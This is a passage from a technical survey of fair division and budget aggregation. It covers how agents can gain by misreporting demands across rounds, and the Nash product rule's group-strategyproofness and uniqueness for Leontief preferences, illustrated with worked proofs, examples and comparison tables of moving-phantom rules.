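| 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 |
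| 2 | 8, 0, 8 | 4 + 0 + 5 = 9 | 8 + 0 + 2 = 10 |
| 3 | 0, 8, 0 | 0 + 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 |

If user 1 sits out the first round, user 2 gets all 8 units. User 1 has received nothing before round 2, so it gets as much as user 3 in that round. By round 3, user 1 has received far less than user 2, and it recovers most of what it gave up. Overall, users 1 and 2 both gain and user 3 loses.

The lie is risky because user 1 has to know what everybody will want later. If user 1 needs nothing in round 3, it ends with 4 units instead of the 6 it would have had by being honest.

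With one good, a user can never gain by asking for more than it needs, and Fikioris and colleagues prove that asking for less can raise its total by at most 50 per cent. The proof compares each user's total with its total when user 1 is honest:

1. When user 1 asks for too little, it frees at most what it would have received in that round. When it reports honestly, the rule may shift earlier gains between users but does not add to them. All the users' gains together therefore never exceed user 1's honest total.
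2. Consider the first round in which user 1's gain would exceed half of its honest total. User 1 must get more in that round than it would have by being honest, so some other user j gets less.
3. In the honest case, the rule gave user j goods that user 1 still wanted, so user j's total was no higher than user 1's. After the lies, the rule gives user 1 goods that user j still wants, so user 1's total is no higher than user j's. User j has therefore gained at least as much as user 1.
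4. These two gains together are at most user 1's honest total, so user 1's gain is at most half of it.

The most a user can gain by lying is between about 41 and 50 per cent. The lower figure comes from some examples with many users, where a lie multiplies the liar's total by nearly √2. The 50 per cent limit still holds if the scheduler guarantees each user a fixed fraction of an equal share in every round.

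### Larger gains with several goods

With several goods, the limit depends on how much users' needs differ. Let ρ be the largest ratio between user 1's need for a good and another user's need for the same good in the same round, both per unit of benefit. If everyone needs some of every good, Fikioris and colleagues prove that user 1 can multiply its total benefit by at most 1 + ρ, and that this limit is tight even with two goods. User 1 can get any gain from misreporting proportions by asking for less instead.

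They explain the large gains with a simpler case that has one good, whose supply changes between rounds along with the users' needs. In round 1 there is 1 unit, and user 1 needs 1 unit per unit of benefit while user 2 needs 0.1. In round 2 there is 0.01 of a unit, and user 1 needs 0.001 per unit of benefit while user 2 needs 1. If both report their needs honestly, each gets a benefit of about 0.91 in round 1 and about 0.01 in round 2.

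If user 1 asks for nothing in round 1, user 2 reaches a benefit of 10. The rule then gives user 1 the whole supply in round 2, so user 1 also reaches 10. User 1's total is almost 11 times its honest total in this example, where ρ is 10. It gains because it gives up the good in the round when it needs a lot of it and gets the good back in the round when it needs hardly any.

If some users don't need every good, a user can also gain by asking for too much. The limit of 1 + ρ no longer applies, and the possible gain grows with the number of goods.

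### Reporting all future needs at once

An agent can gain by asking for less today if the rule allocates goods before everyone's future needs are known. *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds* (Li, Plaxton and Sinha, 2022) studies a single good when agents report their needs for all rounds at the start. Its rule makes the smallest total over all rounds as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The rule is envy-free and group-strategyproof in the stronger sense, and it never leaves any of the good idle when somebody could use it.

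Knowing future demands also makes the division fairer. Suppose three agents own equal shares of 3 units per round. Agent 1 wants 3 units in the first round and nothing later, and the others want 2 units in each of three rounds. If the scheduler has only the current round's reports, it splits the first 3 units equally, and agent 1 ends with 1 unit. If it has all the reports in advance, it gives agent 1 the whole first round and divides the other two rounds between agents 2 and 3, so everyone gets 3 units.

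The drawback is a weaker sharing incentive. An agent that always has some use for the good may have to give up units to agents that need it only in a few rounds. Li and colleagues prove that every agent gets at least half of what it would get by keeping its own share, and that no rule that maximises the smallest total can guarantee more. They also prove that no rule is strategyproof if it maximises the smallest total only among allocations that give every agent at least the value of its own share.

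## Can anyone gain by misstating an ideal split of a shared budget?

When agents choose one budget for everybody, the Nash product rule is group-strategyproof in the strong sense: no group can lie so that some of its members gain and none lose. Agents can gain by lying when the same rule divides private goods. Brandt and colleagues first proved the shared-budget result for donors who fund charities together. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2025) apply it to budgets in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* by treating each of n agents as a donor of 1/n of the money.

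Each agent reports its ideal split of the budget, called its peak. An agent's utility is the lowest ratio of actual to ideal spending on any good. Suppose an agent wants a city to spend 50 per cent of its budget on schools, 30 on roads and 20 on parks, but the city spends 40, 42 and 18. Schools get 80 per cent of the agent's ideal amount, parks get 90 per cent and roads get more than enough, so the agent's utility is 0.8.

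### Averaging the peaks

The simplest way to combine peaks is to average them, but an agent can gain by misreporting its peak. Suppose two agents have the peaks (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). The average is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which gives each agent all it wants of the first item but only half of what it wants of the other item it wants, so each has a utility of 0.5. If agent 1 reports (0.64, 0.36, 0) instead, the average becomes (0.72, 0.18, 0.1) and its utility rises to 0.9.

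Averaging n reports has the same effect as giving each agent 1/n of the budget to spend. Agent 1 gains by leaving more of the first item to agent 2 and spending more on the second item itself. Agent 2 can respond in the same way:

| Latest change | Split | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend in their ideal proportions | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent 1 changes its spending | (0.72, 0.18, 0.10) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
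| Agent 2 changes its spending | (0.656, 0.180, 0.164) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Agent 1 changes its spending again | (0.669, 0.167, 0.164) | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The split approaches (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), where both agents have a utility of 5/6 and neither can gain by spending its half differently. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (*Coordinating charitable donations with Leontief preferences*, 2025) show that a process like this, in which agents repeatedly adjust their spending in response to one another's, can implement their rule.

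The *equilibrium distribution rule* finds this split directly from the agents' reported peaks. At this split, no agent would want to spend its own share differently.

This alone doesn't ensure that no one can gain by lying, because a false report also changes how the rule spends the other people's money. Strategyproofness therefore needs a separate proof.

### Critical items

In the earlier example, one donor has $900 for charities A, B and C, and another has $100 for C and D. If both divide their money equally without coordinating, the four charities get $300, $300, $350 and $50. Each donor's utility is the amount at the worst-funded charity on their list, so the first donor's is 300 and the second's is 50. The extra $50 at C raises neither donor's utility. If the second donor gives the whole $100 to D instead, the charities get $300, $300, $300 and $100. The second donor's utility doubles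 and the first donor's stays the same. The equilibrium distribution rule chooses this split.

An item is *critical* for an agent if it gets the smallest fraction of what the agent wants for it. In the final split, A, B and C are critical for the first donor, and only D is critical for the second. An agent is worse off if any of its critical items gets less money, and better off only if all of them get more.

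A split is an equilibrium if and only if the agents can fund it by each spending its share only on its critical items. An agent that does so cannot gain by changing its spending, because it would have to take money from a critical item. An agent that spends on any other item can gain by spreading a little of that money across all its critical items.

A split is efficient if and only if every funded item is critical for some agent. If a funded item is critical for nobody, moving a little of its money to all the other items helps everybody. If every funded item is critical for somebody, any change to the split takes money from at least one of these items and hurts an agent for whom it is critical. With private goods, an efficient allocation can sometimes be changed without hurting anybody, because agents can pass around a surplus that nobody needs.

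Every equilibrium is efficient, because agents spend money only on items that are critical for them.

### One equilibrium, with the largest Nash product

Brandt and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium split, and that it maximizes the product of utilities. A short proof resembles the one for market equilibrium with private goods.

1. Suppose agent i spends money on item j in the equilibrium. The item is critical for agent i, so the agent's utility cannot grow by a larger factor than the item's funding. If the item gets 10 per cent more under q′, agent i's utility rises by at most 10 per cent.
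2. The factor by which agent i's utility changes is therefore at most the average of these funding factors, weighted by how agent i spends its money.
3. Now average this limit over all agents. Each item's factor, q′ⱼ/qⱼ, has a total weight of qⱼ, the share of the budget that the item gets in the equilibrium. The weighted factors add up to at most 1, because the q′ⱼ add up to 1.
4. The agents' utilities therefore change by factors that average at most 1, so the product of these factors is also at most 1. It equals 1 only if nobody's utility changes, and then q′ must be the same as q, because any change to an efficient split hurts somebody.

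An equilibrium therefore has a larger Nash product than any other split, so there can be only one.

An equilibrium exists because the split with the largest Nash product is one. If it weren't, then by a version of Hall's marriage theorem there would be a group whose critical items together get less money than the group controls. For example, four of ten agents might have critical items that get only 30 per cent of the budget. Moving 0.3 per cent of the budget to these items, in proportion to what they already have, raises the four agents' utilities by 1 per cent each. The other items lose 0.3 of their 70 per cent, so the other six agents lose at most 0.43 per cent each. The product rises by about 1.4 per cent, so it was not the largest possible.

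When donors give different amounts, each donor's utility appears in the product once for every dollar that donor gives, so the first donor's utility of 300 has nine times the weight of the second donor's utility of 100.

### What happens to a liar

The two agents with peaks (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2) each get a utility of 5/6 if they are honest. The table shows what happens if agent 1 lies and agent 2 does not:

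| Agent 1's report | Split | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.80, 0, 0.20) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.82, 0.18, 0) | (0.68, 0.15, 0.17) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0), the truth | (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.63, 0.21, 0.16) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The report (0.82, 0.18, 0), which helped agent 1 under the independent markets mechanism, hurts it here. When agent 1 reports honestly, it is equally short of both items it wants, so a lie that takes money from the second item lowers its utility to about 0.75.

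The general proof also covers coalitions. If a coalition lies and the split changes from q to q′, some items must get less money than before.

1. The agents together spend less on these items than before, so at least one agent, i, spends less on them.
2. Agent i used to spend money on at least one of them. That item was critical for agent i and now gets less, so agent i is worse off by its original report.
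3. Agent i now spends more on some item that did not lose money. If agent i is outside the coalition, its report is the same as before, so this item must now be critical for it. But the item gets at least as much money as before, so agent i's utility can't have fallen, which contradicts step 2.
4. Agent i is therefore a member of the coalition, and the lie has hurt it.

Any lie that changes the split therefore hurts at least one of the liars, so people can't lie to help a friend without hurting one of themselves. The extended version of Dominant Resource Fairness, which divides private goods, lacks this property, because one agent can help another by lying without hurting itself.

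The same argument shows that no group of donors can gain by taking its money back and spending it differently. The other donors' spending stays the same, so the agent in step 1 must belong to the group.

The rule does not achieve secure implementation, because false reports can form a Nash equilibrium with a worse outcome than the truth. Suppose two agents both have the peak (0.8, 0.2) but report (0.5, 0.5). The split is then (0.5, 0.5), which gives each a utility of 0.625. If one agent switches to the truth, the rule spends that agent's half on the first item and the other agent's half on the second, so the split stays the same. Neither agent can gain by switching alone, although both would get a utility of 1 if they switched together.

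### Why the same rule fails for private goods

In the cluster example, the CPU-heavy agent gained under the Nash product rule by claiming to need four times as much memory as it really did. The lie raised the price of memory, so the memory-heavy agent bought fewer CPUs and left more of them for the liar.

Now suppose that two agents with the same proportions as before choose a budget for a single system that both can use in full. Their peaks, or ideal splits between CPUs and memory, are (1/3, 2/3) and (6/7, 1/7). The rule spends half the budget on each item, because the first agent is short of memory and the second is short of CPUs. If the second agent makes the same claim as before, its reported peak is (3/5, 2/5). CPUs still appear to be its critical item, so the split doesn't change.

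Two things protect the shared budget from misreporting. First, nobody uses anything up, so an agent cannot gain by making another agent use less. Second, if a lie takes money from some items, the rule spends at least as much of each honest agent's share on those items as before, which counteracts the lie. In the private market, by contrast, an agent that needs fixed proportions spends more on a good when its price rises, which leaves less for the goods the liar wants.

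The shared-budget outcome is also the only *Lindahl equilibrium*, as Brandt and colleagues show in their work on donations. This is a counterpart of market equilibrium for shared goods. Unlike in a private market, each agent has its own prices, and all agents choose the same split. An agent's price for an item is the fraction of the item's funding that the agent provides. In the example with peaks (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), agent 1 pays for half of the first item, all of the second and none of the third. At these prices, the split (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) costs agent 1 exactly its half of the budget, and it can't afford any split it prefers.

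### Why sharing the budget is not enough

In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) study the Nash product rule for agents who approve of some items and care only about the total that these items get. These agents treat the items they approve of as substitutes, and they can gain by lying.

Suppose four agents approve of {a, b}, {a}, {b, c} and {c}. The Nash product rule gives half the budget to a and half to c, so each agent has a utility of 1/2. If the first agent claims to approve only of b, the rule gives 1/4 to a and 3/8 each to b and c, and that agent's true utility rises to 5/8. It gains because the rule still funds a for the second agent, and hiding its own support for a makes the rule spend more on b.

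An agent with Leontief preferences can't gain from this kind of free-riding, because the rule already spends the agent's money only on the items the agent is shortest of, relative to its ideal split. The donor with $100 supports charity C but pays nothing towards it, even when reporting truthfully.

Aziz and colleagues prove that an agent can at most double its utility by lying under the Nash product rule. This bound holds for all concave utility functions, including Leontief utilities, but agents with Leontief utilities can't gain at all. In their experiments with approval ballots, some agent could gain by lying in almost every case, but the gains were small.

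### Core fair share

The equilibrium distribution rule is not the only rule that is efficient and group-strategyproof. A dictatorship that always adopts agent 1's peak also has both properties, but it can leave everyone else with zero utility. Brandt and colleagues exclude such rules with a fairness condition, *core fair share*.

Core fair share gives every group of agents a claim to its proportional part of the budget. For example, a proposed split violates core fair share if three of ten agents could take 30 per cent of the money and spend it so that, however the others spent the rest, none of the three would be worse off than under the proposed split and at least one would be better off.

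Core fair share guarantees each agent a utility of at least 1/n, because the agent can spend its 1/n of the budget in its ideal proportions. This corresponds to the sharing incentive for private goods. If k agents have the same peak, each must get a utility of at least k/n. For the group of all agents, core fair share is the same as efficiency.

The equilibrium distribution rule satisfies the condition because every group already spends its whole part of the budget on items that are critical for its members. Suppose a group takes its money back and the others spend nothing on those items. To gain, the group would have to give each of these items at least as much as before, and at least one of them more. It can't afford this, because the items together already received at least the group's whole part.

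### The only rule with both properties

Brandt and colleagues also prove that, with Leontief utilities, the Nash product rule is the only continuous rule that is group-strategyproof and satisfies core fair share. A rule is continuous if small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the split.

The proof takes any rule with these properties and any set of peaks, and lets q be the split that the rule chooses.

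1. Change each agent's peak gradually until it contains only the items that are critical for the agent under q, in the same proportions to one another as before. For example, an agent with the peak (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and the split (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) gets half of what it wants of items 2 and 4 and enough of the others. Its new peak is (0, 1/3, 0, 2/3).
2. These changes can't affect the split. If each step is small, continuity ensures that no new item becomes critical for the agent whose peak changes. Strategyproofness in both directions then implies that this agent's utility, measured by its peak before the step, stays the same. If anybody else's utility changed, that agent and the first could form a coalition and gain by misreporting in one direction or the other. So nobody's utility changes, and because q is efficient, the split must stay the same.
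3. With the new peaks, each agent wants only its critical items. If q were not the Nash outcome for these peaks, there would be a group whose critical items together got less than the group's part of the budget. The group could spend its whole part on these items in the same proportions, and all its members would gain. This would violate core fair share, so q must be the Nash outcome for the new peaks.
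4. The items that are critical under q are the same for the old peaks as for the new ones. The spending plan that makes q an equilibrium for the new peaks therefore does the same for the old ones, so q is the Nash outcome for the original peaks too.

Core fair share alone allows many splits. If two agents have the peaks (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), any split that gives each item at least 3/8 satisfies it. The Nash product rule chooses (1/2, 1/2). It is the only rule satisfying core fair share that is also group-strategyproof and continuous.

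Brandt and colleagues don't know whether ordinary strategyproofness is enough for the theorem, but they conjecture that the continuity condition is necessary. Ordinary strategyproofness is enough if agents break ties between splits by comparing the second-smallest fractions, then the third, and so on.

### When donors give more or change their minds

The rule also ensures that no charity gets less when a donor gives more. Suppose the donor who supports C and D gives $500 instead of $100. All four charities then get $350. A and B gain $50 each, although this donor doesn't support them. This donor now pays $150 towards C, which frees some of the first donor's money for A and B.

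The proof is almost the same as for strategyproofness. If some charities lost money, some donor would have to spend less on them and more on others, which step 3 of that proof rules out. Dominant Resource Fairness lacks this guarantee because extra memory in the cluster can leave the CPU-heavy agent worse off.

The rule also satisfies a similar condition for preferences. If an agent wants relatively more of one item and keeps the proportions among the others, that item's share does not fall. In the example where agent 1 lies, reporting (0.82, 0.18, 0) raises the first item's share from 0.67 to 0.68.

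An agent also never does better by staying out of the vote. The split chosen without it already makes the product of the other agents' utilities as large as possible. If the agent takes part, the Nash product rule picks a different split only if that raises the product of all the utilities, so the agent's own utility must rise.

### Computing the split

The logarithm of the Nash product is concave, so standard optimisation software can find the best split to any desired accuracy. Brandt and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could find it exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* that such an algorithm exists.

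They first show that if the agents' ideal proportions are fractions of limited length, so are the amounts in the answer. The critical items link these amounts by simple equations. In the example with peaks (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), both agents are equally short of everything they want, so the first item gets four times as much as each of the others. Since the amounts add up to 1, they are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). For private goods, however, the Nash outcome can involve irrational numbers.

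If we knew in advance which items would be critical for each agent, solving these equations would be enough. But the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, so the algorithm searches for the largest Nash product instead:

1. It chooses a target for the geometric mean of the utilities, halfway between a value that some split is known to reach and one that no split can exceed.
2. It uses a version of the ellipsoid method, a standard technique in convex optimisation, that either finds a split reaching the target or establishes that no sufficiently short solution does.
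3. If it finds a split, it checks whether the agents can fund it by spending only on critical items. If they can, the split is the exact answer. Otherwise, the algorithm raises the target. If no short solution reaches the target, it lowers the target.

Because the exact answer is short, the search ends after a limited number of rounds. If every agent wants equal amounts of the items it supports, as the donors do, a linear program is enough.

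## Why does the same aim fail when people judge a budget by distance?

When agents with Leontief preferences share a budget, the Nash product rule is efficient, strategyproof and fair. Most research on shared budgets assumes that people judge a split by its distance from their ideal split. Under that assumption, a rule can still have all three properties when there are two items, but no rule can when there are at least three items and three agents, even if the fairness requirement is very weak.

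### Measuring the loss

In the usual model, an agent's loss is the sum of the absolute differences between actual and ideal spending (the ℓ1 distance). Take the agent who wants 50 per cent for schools, 30 for roads and 20 for parks, in a city that spends 40, 42 and 18. The loss is 10 + 12 + 2 = 24 points. Overspending on some items always equals underspending on others, so half the loss, 12 points, is money that the agent would have spent elsewhere. The other 88 points are the *overlap* between the split q and the peak p:

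overlap = Σⱼ min(pⱼ, qⱼ)

The smaller the loss, the larger the overlap, so we can use either to decide what an agent prefers.

An agent who judges a budget by distance, and thinks schools and parks are both underfunded, values another dollar for either equally. A Leontief agent gains only if the money goes to the item that has the smallest fraction of its ideal funding. Brandt and colleagues give the example of a conference that divides its time among three countries. For someone whose ideal is (10%, 40%, 50%), the split (0%, 45%, 55%) has an overlap of 90 per cent with that ideal but a Leontief utility of zero, because the first country gets nothing.

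*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) proposes a weak fairness condition called *proportionality*. It applies only when each agent wants the whole budget spent on one item, and it requires each item's share of the budget to equal its share of supporters. If six of ten agents want only schools, three only roads and one only parks, the split must be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

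### Two items

Averaging the peaks is proportional but not strategyproof. With two items, the *uniform phantom rule* is both. It adds n + 1 imaginary votes, or phantoms, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, to the n real votes and takes the median of them all.

Suppose three agents want schools to get 20, 90 and 100 per cent of the budget, and the rest to go to roads. The phantoms are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the median of the three reports and four phantoms is 2/3. The agent who wants 20 per cent would like a lower figure, but any report below 2/3 leaves the median unchanged, and a report above 2/3 can only raise it. The rule is also efficient, because with two items every split between the lowest and the highest peak is efficient.

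Brandt and colleagues prove that this is the only continuous rule for two items that is strategyproof and proportional. The theorem holds whenever agents like a split less the further it moves from their peak in either direction.

To see why, suppose that some continuous, strategyproof rule gives schools 60 per cent. With the other reports fixed, the outcomes that one agent can reach form an interval, and the agent gets the point nearest its peak. An agent whose peak is below 60 per cent must already be at the bottom of its interval, so it could report 0 without changing anything. Similarly, an agent whose peak is above 60 per cent could report 100. After these changes every agent wants a single item, and proportionality determines the outcome. (Agents whose peak is exactly 60 per cent need a slightly longer argument.)

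With only two items, the Nash product rule for Leontief agents is therefore the uniform phantom rule. In the earlier example of a shared computer system, the two agents wanted to spend 1/3 and 6/7 of the budget on CPUs. The median of these numbers and the phantoms 0, 1/2 and 1 is 1/2, the share given by the Nash product rule.

### Moving phantoms

With three or more items, the items' medians usually don't add up to the whole budget. Freeman and colleagues therefore use moving phantoms, which all start at 0 and rise towards 1, each on its own schedule, until the medians add up to 1. Each choice of schedules gives a different rule.

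In the rule that Freeman and colleagues call *independent markets*, the phantoms stay evenly spaced, at 0, x, 2x and so on, while x grows. Suppose three agents have the peaks (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1):

| x | Phantoms | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
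| 0.3 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

For example, when x = 0.2, the seven numbers for item 1 are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and their median is 0.4. The phantoms stop here, and the split is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

A false report can change where the phantoms stop, which might seem to give agents a new way to manipulate. Freeman and colleagues prove that no agent can gain from this, whatever the schedules. Their proof separates the effect of a lie into two steps:

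1. Leave the phantoms where they stopped when the agent was honest. On each item, the lie can only push the median away from the agent's peak. Suppose it raises one median by 0.05 and lowers another by 0.02. The agent's loss grows by 0.07.
2. The medians now add up to 1.03, so the phantoms must move down until the total is 1 again. No median rises, so together they fall by exactly 0.03. Even if all of this helps the agent, its loss shrinks by only 0.03.

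In general, the second step moves the medians by the net change from the first step, which can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes.

### What the known rules give up

One schedule moves the phantoms one at a time, each from 0 to 1. Freeman and colleagues show that the resulting rule minimises the agents' total loss, so it is efficient. But it favours majorities. If 100 agents want only schools and 99 want only roads, the whole budget goes to schools.

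The independent markets mechanism is proportional. It has the same outcome as a game in which each agent may spend up to one credit on each item, and the budget is divided in proportion to the total credits spent on each item. In the example above, the agents spend (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so the totals are 2, 2 and 1 and the split is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The spending game behind the Nash product rule is similar, but each agent has a single share to divide among all the items.

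However, the independent markets mechanism is not efficient. When two agents have peaks (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it chooses (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is closer to both peaks.

Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, propose a compromise called UtilProp. It also moves the phantoms one at a time, but stops each at its position in the uniform phantom rule. This makes the rule proportional, and no other proportional moving-phantom rule ever has a larger total overlap. The table compares the three rules:

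| Peaks | Smallest total loss | Independent markets | UtilProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents (1, 0, 0), 3 agents (0, 1, 0), 1 agent (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| (1/4, 3/4, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (1/8, 3/4, 1/8) | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) |

UtilProp is not efficient in the last row. Moving 1/12 of the budget from item 1 to item 2 would help the second agent without hurting the other two, because the first is short of both items and the third cares only about item 3.

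Any proportional rule can produce much less total overlap than the maximum. Suppose 10 of 100 agents want only schools and each of the other 90 wants a different project. Spending everything on schools gives a total overlap of 10. A proportional rule must spend 10 per cent on schools and 1 per cent on each project, which gives 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. Cembrano and colleagues prove that, with n agents, the maximum total overlap is never more than n/(2√n − 1) times that of UtilProp. For 100 agents this bound is about 5.3, which equals the ratio in this example.

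### The impossibility theorem

Freeman and colleagues proved that the only efficient moving-phantom rule is the one that minimises total loss. This did not rule out a better strategyproof rule outside that family, and *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) later showed that strategyproof rules outside it exist. Brandt and colleagues proved that no rule is efficient, strategyproof and proportional when there are at least three items and three agents who judge by distance.

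For the smallest case, suppose that some rule has all three properties. Three agents use it to divide a budget among buses, schools and parks, listed in that order. Agent 2 always wants everything spent on schools.

1. Suppose agent 1 wants (1/4, 3/4, 0) and agent 3 wants only parks. If agent 1 claimed to want only schools, proportionality would require the split (0, 2/3, 1/3), which has an overlap of 2/3 with agent 1's peak. Honesty must give agent 1 at least as much, so parks get at most 1/3. Schools get at most 2/3, since otherwise an agent 1 who really wanted only schools would report (1/4, 3/4, 0). Schools are therefore below agent 1's ideal of 3/4. If buses got any money, moving a little of it to schools would help agent 2 and hurt nobody. So buses get nothing, and the split is (0, 2/3, 1/3).
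2. Suppose instead that agent 1 wants (1/2, 1/2, 0). By claiming to want only buses, it could get an equal split, with an overlap of 2/3. Its honest overlap must be at least 2/3, and schools can contribute at most 1/2 of the budget to it, so buses get at least 1/6. Schools get at least 1/2, because otherwise moving a little money from buses to schools would again help agent 2 and hurt nobody.
3. Return to the agent 1 who wants (1/4, 3/4, 0) and has an overlap of 2/3. If it reports (1/2, 1/2, 0), it gets the split from step 2, with at least 1/6 for buses and 1/2 for schools. These amounts already give it an overlap of 2/3. If either were larger, the lie would pay, so the split in step 2 must be exactly (1/6, 1/2, 1/3).
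4. The same argument works with agents 1 and 3 swapped, and buses and parks swapped. If agent 1 wants only buses and agent 3 wants (0, 1/2, 1/2), the split is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).
5. Finally, suppose agent 1 wants (1/2, 1/2, 0) and agent 3 wants (0, 1/2, 1/2). By claiming to want only buses, agent 1 could get the split from step 4, with an overlap of 5/6. Parks are worthless to agent 1, so they can get at most 1/6. By claiming to want only parks, agent 3 could get the split from step 3, also with an overlap of 5/6. Schools contribute at most 1/2 to this, so parks must get at least 1/3. No split meets both conditions.

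The argument extends to more items if nobody wants the added ones, since an efficient rule spends nothing on them. To extend it to more agents, Brandt and colleagues add more who want only schools, which changes only the numbers.

The theorem also holds if an agent's loss is the largest single difference between the split and its peak, instead of the sum of the differences. With three items, the largest difference is always half the sum, so the proof above covers both cases. With four or more items, the proof is harder because an efficient split may then fund an item that nobody wants. Brandt and colleagues conjecture that the theorem also holds for other common distances, including straight-line distance.

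Both numbers in the theorem are as small as possible. With only two agents, some moving-phantom rules are efficient and proportional for any number of items.

### Why Leontief agents escape the conflict

In step 2, an equal split would be inefficient because agent 1 doesn't mind if money moves from buses to schools. The rule must therefore take money from buses, which gives agent 1 a reason to claim it wants only buses.

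A Leontief agent with the peak (1/2, 1/2, 0) needs buses and schools equally, so taking money from buses would lower its utility from the 2/3 it gets at an equal split. The equal split is therefore efficient, and the Nash product rule chooses it in steps 2, 4 and 5. As a result, neither agent 1 nor agent 3 can change the allocation by claiming to want a single item.

### A rule that is safe for one kind of agent

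Since the two models disagree about which changes help an agent, a rule can be strategyproof in one and not in the other. In an earlier example, a Leontief agent has the peak (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the other agent has the peak (0.8, 0, 0.2). Under independent markets, the Leontief agent gains by reporting (0.82, 0.18, 0). This lie lowers the second item's median from 0.2 to 0.18, and the phantoms then rise until the first item has gained 0.02.

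An agent who judges by distance loses 0.02 on one item and gains 0.02 on another, so its loss stays at 0.4. The Leontief agent's utility rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

The Nash product rule has the opposite problem. Suppose agent 1's peak is (1/2, 1/2, 0) and agent 2's is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The rule chooses (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but if agent 1 instead reports (5/12, 7/24, 7/24), it chooses that budget.

| Agent 1's report | Split | Overlap with its peak | Leontief utility |
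|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 0), the truth | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| (5/12, 7/24, 7/24) | (5/12, 7/24, 7/24) | 0.708 | 0.583 |

The lie moves money from the third item, which agent 1 doesn't want, to the first. It also takes a little from the second. An agent who judges by distance accepts that loss in return for the gain on the other two items, but a Leontief agent does not.

Cembrano and colleagues use the same example to prove a more general result. Suppose a rule gives each agent an equal share of the budget and spends it only on items that get no more than the agent wants. This restriction is the counterpart, for distance, of spending only on critical items. No such rule is strategyproof if it treats all items alike.

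### Agents who only care about a total

A similar impossibility holds when agents approve of some items and care only about the total that these items get. In 2005, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong conjectured that no efficient and strategyproof rule can always give some money to at least one item that each agent approves of. They proved this only for rules that treat all agents alike and all items alike, and that guarantee each of the n agents at least 1/n of the budget for its approved items. In *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (2021), Brandt, Brandl and colleagues proved the conjecture without these extra conditions for at least six agents and four items. They used a computer to find the proof, which covers 386 combinations of ballots.

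If the rule must treat all agents alike and all items alike, a much shorter proof is enough. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in a later talk also titled *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, outline one with five agents, who approve of {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {a, b}.

1. Swapping b and c gives the same collection of ballots, so b and c must get equal amounts. Both amounts are positive, because the fourth agent must get something. The fifth agent doesn't approve of c, so its total is less than the whole budget.
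2. Suppose the fifth agent reports {b, d} instead. Now swapping c and d gives the same ballots, so c and d get equal amounts. If these were positive, the rule could move all of c's money to a and all of d's to b. The first agent would gain and nobody would lose. An efficient rule therefore gives c and d nothing, and the whole budget goes to a and b.
3. The fifth agent truly approves of a and b, so the lie has given it everything it wanted.

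In both impossibility proofs, an agent gains by hiding its support for a popular item. In the distance proof that item is schools, and agents 1 and 3 can each get more of what they want this way. Here the item is a, and the fifth agent gains by leaving it off its ballot. In both models, an agent doesn't care how money is divided among items that it likes and that are still below its ideal. Efficiency therefore favours items with many supporters, so an agent can rely on others to support those items and use its own report to influence the rest.

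In both models, rules exist that have any two of the three properties:

| Property given up | Agents who judge by distance | Agents who approve of items |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Minimise the total loss | Spend everything on the items with the most approvals |
| Efficiency | Independent markets or UtilProp | Spend each agent's share on its approved items that have the most approvals |
| Strategyproofness | A version of the Nash product rule | The Nash product rule |

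## What kinds of cheating and what preferences does the guarantee leave out?

Strategyproofness means that an agent can't gain by misstating the proportions it wants. It doesn't rule out gains from other kinds of cheating, such as registering under several names or hiding goods the agent owns. The proofs also assume Leontief preferences, but some people and computing jobs don't want goods in fixed proportions.

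### Registering twice

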